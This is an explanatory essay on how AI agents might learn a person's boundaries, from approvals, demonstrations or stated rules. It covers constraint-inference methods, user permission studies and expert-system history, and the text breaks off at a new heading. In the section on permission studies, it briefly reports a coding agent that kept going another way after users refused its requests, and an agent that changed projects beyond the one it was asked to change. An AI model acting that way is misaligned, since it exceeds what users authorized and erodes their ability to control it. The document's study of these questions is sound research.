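# Learning People's Boundaries from What They Do and What They Say

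## What a boundary is and what would show where it lies

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person, for example by sending email, booking travel, paying bills or editing files. To do this acceptably, it has to know what the person wants done and which actions the person wants it never to take, or not to take without asking. Such a limit is a boundary, something a person wants others, including an AI system, to respect while they pursue a goal. Developers can look for a person's boundaries in what the person does (the choices they make, the requests they approve or refuse, the way they carry out a task themselves) or in the rules the person states. What people do is often inconsistent with what they say. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied some version of the choice between these two sources, mostly without AI agents in mind.

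Suppose an assistant has access to its owner's email, calendar and payments. When she set it up, she told it to "never read my private messages." Since then it has asked to read them three times, and she has pressed Allow each time. The first time, she needed a door code that a friend had texted her. The second time, the assistant was checking the date of a dinner. The third request came late in the evening, among a run of other prompts. Now she asks it to order a birthday present for her sister, whose messages probably mention what she would like. Under the owner's instruction, the assistant should not read the messages or even ask to, but her past approvals suggest she would let it.

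Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested nearly this case with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. They first answered whether an assistant should read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", choosing from "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never". They then supervised a simulated day of the assistant's actions, and in the evening it tried to read those messages. Some people who had answered "Never" to questions like this one later approved the action they had ruled out.

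### Boundaries, goals and tastes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". For example, the owner prefers an aisle seat to a window seat. A goal is an outcome she wants, such as a present that suits her sister. A boundary differs from both because it rules out options regardless of how well they would serve the goal. She can care a lot about the present and still want her messages left alone.

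Computer scientists build this difference into the mathematics. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, use the standard form, the constrained Markov decision process. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It earns an expected reward $J_r(\pi)$ and runs up an expected cost $J_c(\pi)$, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

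$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a cap on the cost. For a self-driving car, getting passengers to their destination quickly belongs in the reward and obeying traffic law belongs in the constraint. For the assistant, the reward function would score how well and how cheaply it buys the present, and the cost would go up by 1 each time it opened a private message. If $\alpha$ is zero, no present is good enough to justify opening one. Suppose the designer instead drops the cap and subtracts a penalty from the reward for each message opened. Then a good enough present pays for the intrusion. A preference, however strong, has a price in this sense, and a strict boundary has none.

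Boundaries also tend to carry over from one task to the next. An owner who does not want her messages read to help choose a present probably does not want them read to book a dinner either. Baert and colleagues give this as a reason to learn constraints separately from goals. In their own tests, however, the inferred constraints transferred poorly between tasks. A simulated robot navigating to a target earned an average reward of 13.9 under constraints learned from that task, but 0.5 under constraints learned from a robot pushing a box, because the box-pushing constraints were too strict. This is a problem with the inferred constraints, and it leaves open whether the boundaries themselves carry over.

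Many real limits are less absolute than a cap of zero. *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2023) treats manners, rules and laws as constraints on the pursuit of goals. It separates hard constraints, which require or prohibit a choice, from soft constraints, which only make a choice more or less desirable and give way when something more important conflicts with them. For example, student drivers in the United States learn to stay three seconds behind the car in front. When another car cuts in, braking hard to restore the gap may be more dangerous than the short gap, so a sensible driver knowingly breaks the rule for a while and drops back gradually.

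The same kind of action can be a hard limit for one person and a soft one for another. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about the permissions they give to AI agents. Of these, 23.4% said they would never allow an agent to delete files, while 69.2% said they were less likely to allow it than other things. For access to email or other personal information, 58.9% said they would never allow it.

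The word "never" does not settle whether a limit is hard. If the owner were unconscious in a hospital and her messages listed her allergies, she would presumably want someone to read them. Wray and colleagues point out that people usually leave out the circumstances in which a rule applies, and that its terms are often vague. "Private" surely covers the chat with her sister, but it may not cover a delivery notice, and it is unclear whether a search that returns a single line counts as reading. A machine can apply a rule that forbids an action or one that forbids a result, but somebody has to work out which she meant. Salerno and colleagues contrast forbidding an agent to read a passwords file with forbidding anything that requires the password. If the owner's email account holds a backup of her messages, a constraint that blocks only the messaging app leaves the backup open.

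### Why mistakes about boundaries cost more

If the assistant books a window seat for someone who likes the aisle, the harm is small and about the same as that of the opposite mistake. Mistakes about boundaries do more harm in one direction than the other. Yan makes this point about software that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do. Labeling a dangerous tool harmless may let it bypass the user's rule, while labeling a harmless tool dangerous usually leads to an unneeded prompt or a blocked action.

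Let $p$ be the chance that an action crosses a boundary, $L$ the harm if it does, and $c$ the nuisance of asking first. The expected harm of going ahead is $pL$, so the assistant should ask whenever $pL > c$, or equivalently $p > c/L$. If crossing the boundary is fifty times as bad as an interruption, the assistant should ask whenever the chance exceeds 2%. Now suppose three approvals make it 90% likely that the owner has no objection to a fourth reading. That would be enough confidence on a question of taste, but here the remaining 10% chance of an objection is five times the threshold, so the assistant should still ask.

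This assumes that a question takes little effort to answer and that the user will think before answering, and neither is guaranteed. Caution also leads to repeated unnecessary interruptions. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the sorting software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending the doubtful cases to the user reduced the missed stops to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

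The size of $L$ depends partly on whether the action can be undone. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied treated deleting a file they could restore very differently from making an irreversible change to the system. Reading is irreversible too, since nobody can undo an assistant's past use of a message. Trust can also suffer. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach still respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues think an agent can severely damage trust if it keeps pursuing what the user believes they have already refused.

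### Preferences in choices and in words

Behavioral data include demonstrations (records of a person doing a task), choices, approvals, refusals and corrections. A revealed preference is a preference inferred from a person's choices. If a man buys a pastry every morning when fruit is beside it at the same price, an observer will conclude that he prefers pastry.

The idea comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed to define preferences by choices and leave out mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. Taken literally, his proposal removes the puzzle about the assistant, because the owner's three approvals would be her preference rather than evidence of it, and her instruction would have nothing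 to contradict. But most economists did not go that far, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and Samuelson may have had second thoughts too. The usual view now is that a preference is a state of mind and that choices are evidence of it, which can mislead.

A stated preference is one that a person reports in words, as when the man with the pastry says in a survey that he prefers fruit. Economists have mostly distrusted such reports, while psychologists have mostly relied on them. This split led to *Elicitation of Preferences*, a volume from a symposium that Daniel McFadden organized at Berkeley. Critics usually object that survey questions are hypothetical. *Econometrics of Stated Preferences* repeats the usual defense that there may be no choices to observe for a new product or for something nobody sells. An AI agent has the same problem on its first day, and again whenever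 it gains an ability its owner has never seen it use.

The man's survey answer states a preference, which describes him and can be wrong. When the owner states a rule, such as "Never read my private messages", she also gives the assistant an instruction. That instruction stands until she changes it, even if she predicts her own conduct badly.

### What people do and what they think one ought to do

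When an assistant knows little about its owner, it may fall back on what people in general do and think, and here too conduct and opinion can differ. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what most of them approve or disapprove of.

Their everyday example was litter. They put handbills under the windshield wipers of cars in a hospital parking garage and watched what 139 returning drivers did with them. When the experimenters had scattered trash on the floor beforehand, 41% of the drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when the floor was clean. People still widely disapproved of littering, so anyone inferring the rules from the dirty floor would have wrongly concluded that littering was fine. A 2021 replication by Bergquist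 and colleagues, described in FORRT's *Social Norms*, again found that the state of the surroundings affected littering. It also found that a single piece of litter could prompt people to litter, whereas the 1990 theory had predicted that it would make them litter less.

In an experiment at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, theft differed widely depending on which of the two norms a sign stated. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, placed marked pieces of petrified wood along the paths and counted how many disappeared. Visitors stole 7.92% of the pieces when the sign reported that many past visitors had taken wood, and 1.67% when it asked them not to take any.

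The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri also considers people's beliefs about each other. In her account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people follow a social norm provided they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe others think people should (a normative expectation). Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbors did, so the shared habit alone does not make it a social norm. People can also misjudge what others accept. In one study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Asking them what landlords in general accept would have produced a stricter rule than any of them held.

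So the assistant couldn't locate this owner's boundary by counting what other owners allow or by polling them on what they think is proper. Most owners might let their assistants read messages and also think that assistants shouldn't. She could differ from them in both what she allows and what she thinks is proper.

### Three yardsticks

Judging whether conduct or words better reveal a person's boundaries requires a standard for the right answer. At least three standards are possible: the person's later choices, what they endorse on reflection, and what they authorized.

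Later choices are the easiest to score. A researcher infers a boundary, waits for the next request and checks whether the person approves it. In the running example, the three approvals predict a fourth, and the prediction is right if she presses Allow.

Reflective endorsement means what the owner would stand by after thinking it over, knowing the relevant facts and without pressure to move on. It is probably closest to what people mean by someone's "real" boundary, but it is hard to measure. Yan's study measured it roughly by having participants mark each action that had gone through as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". These were quick judgments at the end of a session of about eleven minutes, and they left out everything the participants or their rules had blocked. The owner may also have no definite boundary before she reflects. Philosophers distinguish gaps in a person's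 preferences that thinking can fill in only one way from gaps it could fill in several. If the owner has never considered whether hints about presents are private, thinking about it may settle the boundary for the first time.

Authorization is the permission a person actually gave, which Yan distinguishes from personal preference. For example, a task that includes getting to the airport requires a $35 ride, but the traveler may still want the assistant to ask before paying. Reading the traveler's bank transactions might help with the budget, but the task doesn't call for it, so Yan counts it as overreach, meaning an action that goes beyond what the task authorized. Technical access doesn't amount to authorization either. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well.

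Even a perfect prediction that the owner would say yes is not permission. Her three approvals authorized three readings. The plainest interpretation is that "never" still applies to the fourth, though one could argue that she has relaxed the rule by approving so often.

The choice of yardstick can change a result without any change in the data. Yan found 56 cases in which a participant had answered "Never" to an action outside the task and later faced a prompt for that same action. Participants approved it in 24 of them. Scored on later choices, the "Never" answers were right 32 times out of 56, or 57%. Scored on whether the original task authorized the action, they were right 56 times out of 56, because every one of these actions was overreach. (The 57% may also be unfairly low. These people had set their rule for the whole category to "ask"; those who set it to "never" saw no prompt that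 they could approve.)

A study scored on later choices therefore favors behavioral data, because the same buttons, habits and hurry shape both past and future clicks. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue more than preference. If the owner presses Allow on nine prompts out of ten without reading them, a program that always predicts Allow will be right 90% of the time. It will look far better than her stated rule, but its score won't indicate whether she wants her messages read. If researchers instead measure endorsement with a questionnaire, earlier answers in words have an advantage over clicks, and a test of authorization favors explicit instructions almost by definition. So a report that behavior did better or worse than stated rules means little until one knows what the researchers scored them against.

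## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Suppose five delivery drivers all pass up a shortcut and take the main road. A newcomer watching them might guess that the shortcut is closed to vans. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning attempts to automate this kind of guess. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and finds by trial and error what behavior scores well. The inverse problem starts from behavior and works back to what could have produced it. Most early work on this problem tried to infer people's reward functions. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward function was known and looked for constraints that would explain why people did not earn more reward.

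### How the inference works

Scobee and Sastry use the constrained Markov decision process introduced above, with the cap on cost set to zero. In the example, the van's position is a state and each turn is an action that leads to another state with some probability. A constraint is then a set $C$ of forbidden combinations of state and action. It can rule out a place, a kind of move, or anything with a certain feature, such as every street with a weight limit.

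The method also needs demonstrations and an assumption about how people choose. Scobee and Sastry assume that people mostly do what earns the most reward but sometimes settle for less. They use the maximum-entropy model, which makes the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ (a whole sequence of states and actions) proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is its total reward. Under a constraint, forbidden trajectories have probability zero and the others become more likely. The probability of a set $\mathcal D$ of $N$ independent demonstrations is

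$$P(\mathcal D\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}\,\mathbb 1_C(\xi_i)}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi}e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb 1_C(\xi)$$

where $\mathbb 1_C(\xi)$ is 1 if $C$ permits the trajectory and 0 if it does not. The search is for the $C$ that makes this probability, the likelihood, as large as possible.

If any demonstration breaks $C$, the product is zero. Otherwise $C$ affects only $Z(C)$, which shrinks as $C$ rules out more of what people would probably have done. So the best constraint rules out as much expected behavior as possible without ruling out anything people actually did. Taken literally, this means banning everything nobody did, which is useless.

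Scobee and Sastry avoid that with a greedy algorithm, which takes the best single step each time. It starts with no constraints. For each place, move or feature that no demonstration includes, it computes how likely an unconstrained person would have been to include it. It bans the most likely one, recomputes the probabilities and repeats. It stops when the next ban would improve the fit between predicted and observed behavior by less than a set threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure fit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They prove that the algorithm's bans remove at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

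### A worked example

Let the short street be worth 10 to a driver, the main road 8 and a ring road 6.

| Route | Reward | $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Probability with no ban | Probability if the short street is banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short street | 10 | 22,026 | 86.7% | 0% |
| Main road | 8 | 2,981 | 11.7% | 88.1% |
| Ring road | 6 | 403 | 1.6% | 11.9% |

If nothing is banned, the probability that all five drivers take the main road is $0.117^5$, or about 0.00002. If the short street is banned, the probability is $0.881^5$, or about 0.53, roughly 24,000 times as high. Someone who initially thought a ban was as likely as not should now put the odds of a ban at about 24,000 to 1.

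If there were also a long detour through a farmyard, worth only 2, a driver banned from the short street would take it about once in 460 trips even if it were allowed. Banning the detour too would make the five choices only about 1% more probable. So the demonstrations provide almost no evidence about the farmyard, however strongly the farmer objects to vans. The same thing happened in Scobee and Sastry's simulated test, where travelers crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. One of the true constraints banned diagonal moves up and to the left. Hardly anyone would have made such a move anyway, and the algorithm missed the ban even with 100 demonstrations.

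This matters for AI agents because they can do things no person would bother to do. To choose a present for a friend, a program could read ten years of the friend's messages in seconds. Nobody does this by hand, so no demonstration shows people declining to do it.

The algorithm could make the opposite mistake with the ring road. Banning it too would raise the likelihood from 0.53 to 1 and reduce the divergence by about 0.13. That exceeds the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main tests, so the algorithm would ban the ring road. Yet even if the road were open, there would be a 53% chance that none of five drivers took it. In the grid tests, false bans became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with a lower threshold.

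Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking across a room. They first learned a reward function from walks across the empty floor, then put an obstacle in the middle and gave the algorithm the new paths. It correctly detected the obstacle in the center. It marked only some of the blocked squares, but enough to make visits to the rest unlikely. It also wrongly marked three free squares. This was a favorable case because the volunteers had good reason to cross the middle of the room.

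### Neural, Bayesian and soft versions

The greedy algorithm has to list every candidate constraint, which is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a neural network. The network outputs a number $\phi(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, the probability that action $a$ is allowed in state $s$ (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). Training alternates between two steps. The program first finds a policy that earns a high reward under the current constraint. It then adjusts the network to raise $\phi$ for what the demonstrators did and lower it for what the policy did. When the policy behaves like the demonstrators, the adjustments cancel out and training stops. An extra term penalizes unnecessary restrictions.

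The methods above produce one best guess. Bayesian versions give each possible constraint a probability, which is closer to what an assistant needs to decide whether to ask. Suppose a designer starts by guessing that 1% of routes are banned. After watching the five drivers, the probability of a ban is over 99% for the short street, about 2% for the ring road and still about 1% for the farmyard. With the earlier example's 2% threshold for asking, the assistant would drive through the farmyard without asking. But that 1% is only the designer's starting guess, and if the designer had guessed 5%, the assistant would have asked, given the same evidence. A version by Subramanian and colleagues, which the survey also describes, lets developers choose a confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. Developers can also use it to decide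 when they have enough demonstrations.

Soft constraints represent limits that people sometimes exceed. Suppose a sixth driver takes the short street. Under a strict ban, the likelihood becomes zero, so the algorithm has to reject the ban even though five of the six drivers avoided the street. If using the street instead carries a penalty, the best fit is about 3.5, which makes the street worth 6.5 instead of 10. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) learn such penalties in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, with the nominal reward function known in advance. Gaurav and colleagues keep the cost separate from the reward and cap its expected total at a positive value, so some trajectories may exceed the cap if others stay well below it.

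Glazier and colleagues tested their method on 9-by-9 grids like Scobee and Sastry's. Given 100 demonstrations, it rarely reported penalties where there were none, even when one move in ten failed and sent the traveler in a random direction. Each true penalty was 50, though, which was more than the roughly 45 deducted for crossing the whole grid diagonally. The simulated travelers therefore had little reason to accept a penalty, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method would learn the milder limits people trade off in daily life.

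The researchers counted only false constraints, not missed ones. They argue that missed constraints are not a meaningful measure because demonstrations may contain no information about a blocked square in a corner nobody would visit. That is fair to the algorithm, but for someone who wants an agent to respect her boundaries, a missed constraint is usually more harmful than a false one.

### Learning from several tasks

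A driver with a parcel for the house behind the farmyard would have a reason to cut through it. If she goes around, her route is evidence of a constraint, which the other five drivers' routes could not provide. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) used this idea to infer constraints shared by several tasks, such as that a self-driving car should avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to neural networks. Its example of a shared constraint is that a kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

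For a single task, they look for a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_\pi\; J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_c\; J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\le 0$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, $r$ the known reward and $c$ any candidate constraint. The learner should earn at least as much as the demonstrator without running up a higher cost under any of the candidates. The program solves this as a game. One player looks for the most rewarding policy under the current constraint, and the other picks the constraint that penalizes this policy most relative to the demonstrator. With one task, the second player tends to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. With several tasks, it must choose one constraint for all of them, and behavior that a demonstrator shows in one task keeps it from being too strict in another. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations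 using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts the same procedure.

Finding the true constraint would take a great deal of data. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner can find it given as many suitably different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, if each expert would have received more reward without the constraint. For a 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves, that means 648 experts. Kim and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee: if new tasks resemble the ones in the data, a learner that has seen enough of them will be about as safe as the demonstrators on average. It can still act unsafely in a rare task where breaking the constraint brings an unusually high reward.

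A penalty and a ban can also lead to different behavior in new tasks. The penalty of 3.5 and a strict ban both keep most drivers off the short street while the main road is open. If the main road closes, a driver who weighs the penalty will prefer the short street, which scores 6.5, to the ring road, which scores 6. Under the ban, the driver must take the ring road. Liu, Xu and colleagues use a similar pair of routes to show that penalties depend on the rewards in the new setting while constraints do not. Whether the penalty or the ban carries over correctly depends on the reason for the limit. A fire lane should stay clear even when the main road is closed, but residents who dislike the noise might accept a few vans.

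Glazier and colleagues successfully transferred penalties between grids. They learned the penalties on one grid and used them as a starting point on 50 others, where the colored squares, penalized squares and endpoints had moved. The learner earned higher rewards and matched the demonstrators more closely than when it learned from scratch. But it also received 50 new demonstrations on each new grid, which helped greatly and which an assistant facing a new task may not have. Transfer can go badly without such demonstrations, as it did when the box-pushing constraints of Baert and colleagues were too strict for a robot navigating to a target.

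### Unknown rewards, habits and lapses

The 24,000-to-1 odds depend on the short street being worth 10. If it has speed bumps that the researcher did not know about, and is worth only 7 to the drivers, the same five choices favor a ban by only about 4 to 1. This modest error in the reward function removes nearly all the evidence for a ban, and nothing in the drivers' behavior would reveal the error.

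Researchers have tried to relax this assumption. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a method for demonstrators who want different things. It sorts their trajectories into groups, learns separate reward weights for each group, and attributes whatever all the groups avoid to a shared constraint. This should help when some drivers care about speed and others about fuel, but the method would still infer a constraint from a dislike that everyone shares. Lindner and colleagues do without the reward function and allow only mixtures of demonstrated behavior, treating anything else as unsafe. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited in this way may perform very badly on a new task.

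Habit and inability can look like bans too. If the drivers follow the route they were taught, all five will almost certainly take the main road. Habit then explains the data about twice as well as a ban does, and watching more drivers from the same company would not help tell the two apart. Scobee and Sastry deliberately treat inability as a constraint. They use the example of a general model of cars with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car may stay under 100 km/h because of a speed limit and under 4 m/s² because its engine can do no more. The reason doesn't matter for predicting that car, but it does matter when a more capable machine takes over the task, because nobody set the engine's limit as a boundary. Similarly, an owner who never sorts her 30,000 old emails may be delighted if an assistant does it.

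The assistant faces a further difficulty because the owner's boundary does not apply to the owner herself. She reads her private messages all day, and if the assistant took this as a demonstration, it would conclude that it may read them too. The methods above assume that the learner and the demonstrators are subject to the same constraints, which is reasonable for two vans on one road but not for a person and her assistant. Approvals and refusals avoid this problem because they concern what the assistant may do.

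People also break their own rules. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of this by adding random actions to the demonstrations of a simulated running robot, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the true constraint. The robots that learned from these trajectories also broke it more often. A neural maximum-entropy method held up best of the four tested, but it too did much worse at 80%. Lapses that follow a pattern are probably harder to handle than random ones. If drivers use the short street whenever they are late, a method that expects random error may wrongly infer that they consider the street acceptable.

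### What behavior alone cannot settle

These failures arise because the observer has to guess both what people want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given. So an observer who knew what someone would do in every possible situation could still attribute any wants to them.

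The second result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when faced with such ambiguity, does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as possible, such as that the person wants nothing and merely happens to act this way, or that they want to take exactly the actions they take and so never make a mistake. Any sensible explanation $(p, R)$ also has an opposite, $(-p, -R)$, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and is perversely bad at getting it. The opposite fits the behavior equally well and takes hardly any longer to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones because they must describe in detail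 how people's judgment goes wrong.

The owner may be happy to have her messages read, or she may mind but approve the prompts just to dismiss them. Her three approvals fit both explanations, and ten more would fit both just as well.

People read each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, such as ideas about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a few of these "normative assumptions", together with plenty of data, would be enough to infer what people want. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning already makes some, namely that the reward is known and that errors are random, which is why it can give a definite answer to the route example. Armstrong and Mindermann think the assumption of random error is too strong, since people err in systematic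 ways and repeated mistakes distort the inference.

Kim and colleagues offer a more practical answer, though they are discussing constraints and not this theorem. They call exact recovery of the true constraint a "red herring" on realistic problems. A robot only needs to be as safe as the demonstrators in the situations it will actually meet, which doesn't require knowing what is forbidden everywhere. For example, a kitchen robot that learns from careful cooks doesn't need to know why they are careful. This answer works only if the demonstrators respect the boundary themselves. An assistant that is only as careful with private messages as a tired owner pressing Allow would repeat her lapses.

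One could also ask her. An answer such as "I was tired when I pressed that" supplies an assumption about her planner that no record of clicks contains. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that a person's own account settles the matter, because something as slight as the order of the questions can change how people judge their own values. But even an unstable answer is enough to rule out the theories that she wants nothing or wants the reverse of everything she does, which her behavior and a preference for simple explanations could not exclude.

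### Tests with known constraints

Researchers can score these methods only if they know which constraints the demonstrators follow. Liu, Luo and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers obey, so they built constraints into simulations, trained programs to respect them, and used those programs as the demonstrators. A good score on such a test shows that a method can recover a rule the experimenters chose when the behavior is near-ideal, but not that it can find a person's boundaries.

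Even on these terms, the 2022 results were uneven, and none of the four methods was best on every task. Five tasks involved simulated robots that had to stay on one side of a line. In two more, a car drove on a highway reconstructed from recordings of real traffic, with a speed limit of 40 meters per second or a minimum gap of 20 meters. The best method overall, a Bayesian one the researchers had developed, broke the constraint in none of 100 test runs with one robot but in 59% with another. On the highway, it broke the speed limit in 24% of runs and the minimum gap in 31%. Another method broke both highway constraints less often, but only by driving so badly that it earned far less reward.

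*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) reports considerably better results, with a method that doesn't require any robot to break the rule during learning. The method first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions and uses the learned model to predict the outcomes. If a changed version would have earned more reward, the method treats it as probably forbidden, because a good demonstrator would otherwise have done it. The paper proves that this reasoning is valid if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact.

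They compared the method with an earlier one, ICSDICE, which also receives examples of behavior that may break the rule. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap averaged 0.707 for the new method and 0.425 for ICSDICE. Every method marked the 15% of positions it scored as most likely to be forbidden, which made the task somewhat easier because no method had to estimate how much of the maze was forbidden. When a planner used the new method's maps to reach a goal, it spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden places, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. A planner with the true map still spent up to 6% of its time there because it clipped corners.

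In five robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by between 34.6% and 96.8% relative to ICSDICE. The average number of forbidden steps in a 1,000-step episode fell from 87.5 to 2.8 for one four-legged robot and from 82.3 to 15.3 for another. These are large reductions, but a person who wanted the robot never to take a forbidden step would not be satisfied with 15 per episode.

In a simpler test, the methods were given the form of the constraint and had to find only one number. Two robots were forbidden to go further back than −3 on a line. From a single demonstration, a related method by Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit at −2.98 for one robot but at −2.05 for the other, which is too strict. ICSDICE estimated it at −1.23 and −3.99, too strict for the first robot and too lax for the second. In the main tests, all these methods were still given the true reward function, and the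 demonstrators were programs trying to maximize it. People may be harder to learn from, although someone who is deliberately teaching may make a forbidden area more obvious than a program would.

### Rules that people can read

The owner of a neural network that marks forbidden states can't read the rule it has learned, so she can't easily correct it. Some researchers therefore try to extract rules in a readable form. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Their program observes simulated shoppers in a supermarket. It records an action as obligatory if every shopper takes it in a given situation, and as permitted if only some do. It treats all other actions as forbidden unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

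The program then looks for situations that all the shoppers pass through and notes what changed between them. From this it can infer general rules, such as that a shopper must at some point have a basket and must later have paid for the goods. Scheutz and Little report that their agent learned faster than standard methods and broke no norms in the shopping task. They acknowledge that an action may look obligatory only because it was the best one, and that an action nobody took may be inefficient rather than forbidden. In the supermarket, paying is a real obligation, but people take a basket mainly because it is convenient. The program gives both rules the same status, though a person reading the list would notice the difference.

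Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, also learn written rules, but allow exceptions. Their program learns to drive in a traffic simulation and looks for moves that seem best under its current policy but that the expert drivers never make. A second program generalizes from these moves to a logical rule. It produced two readable rules: do not leave the road, and do not enter a junction on a red light. Breaking a rule incurs a penalty, and newer rules carry larger penalties than older ones. When Deane and Ray added a pothole and demonstrations of drivers going around it, the program learned to avoid the pothole even if it had to leave the road briefly, whereas a strict ban on leaving the road would have left the car stuck.

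Somebody has to supply the vocabulary for readable rules. The program could express "stay on the road" because its language had a term for being on the road. A rule about private messages would need a term for "private", and defining that term is the hard part. Deane and Ray also let a user reject a proposed rule or point the program toward a possible exception, such as the pothole. They illustrate this with a case study but give no figures for how much it improves the rules.

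## Asking people for their rules: the record of expert systems

A programmer can ask someone for a rule instead of inferring it from their behavior. Programmers often did this in the 1970s and 1980s to build expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice, such as how to diagnose an infection, and explain it on request. Most of the rules they collected described a skill rather than a boundary, but some were prohibitions. Experts had trouble stating both kinds, which bears on what an owner can tell her assistant.

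### Interviews and the bottleneck

A knowledge engineer, a computer scientist who specialized in this work, interviewed the expert and turned the answers into if-then rules. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes how a program uses such rules. It keeps a list of facts about the current case and looks for rules whose "if" part matches them. It picks one and carries out the "then" part, which may add a fact, ask the user a question or give advice. Then it looks for matching rules again. If the user asks why, it displays the rules it used.

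Experts were confident they could state their rules, and engineers at first believed them. But the interviews often took months, and Michie thought that after nearly ten years no more than ten systems were earning money. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, had called the transfer of knowledge from expert to program the "bottleneck problem" of applied artificial intelligence, and it became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) attributes it to experts who are unavailable, or who are unwilling or unable to put into words everything relevant that they know.

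Interviews may distort experts' answers. Bloomfield points out in *Capturing expertise by rule induction* that experts have to reflect on their work in an abstract and artificial way, and may say what they think the engineer wants to hear. They also leave out knowledge that determines when their stated rules apply, which can matter more than the rules themselves.

Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh tested whether the problem grows with the difficulty of the skill. He reports that the more complex the skill, the larger the share that the expert cannot put into words. He calls the results conclusive but gives no figures. He also had a stake in the answer because he was a director of a company whose software derived rules from examples instead of interviews, as he declared in Bratko and Michie, *Some comments on rule induction*.

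### Rules without their reasons

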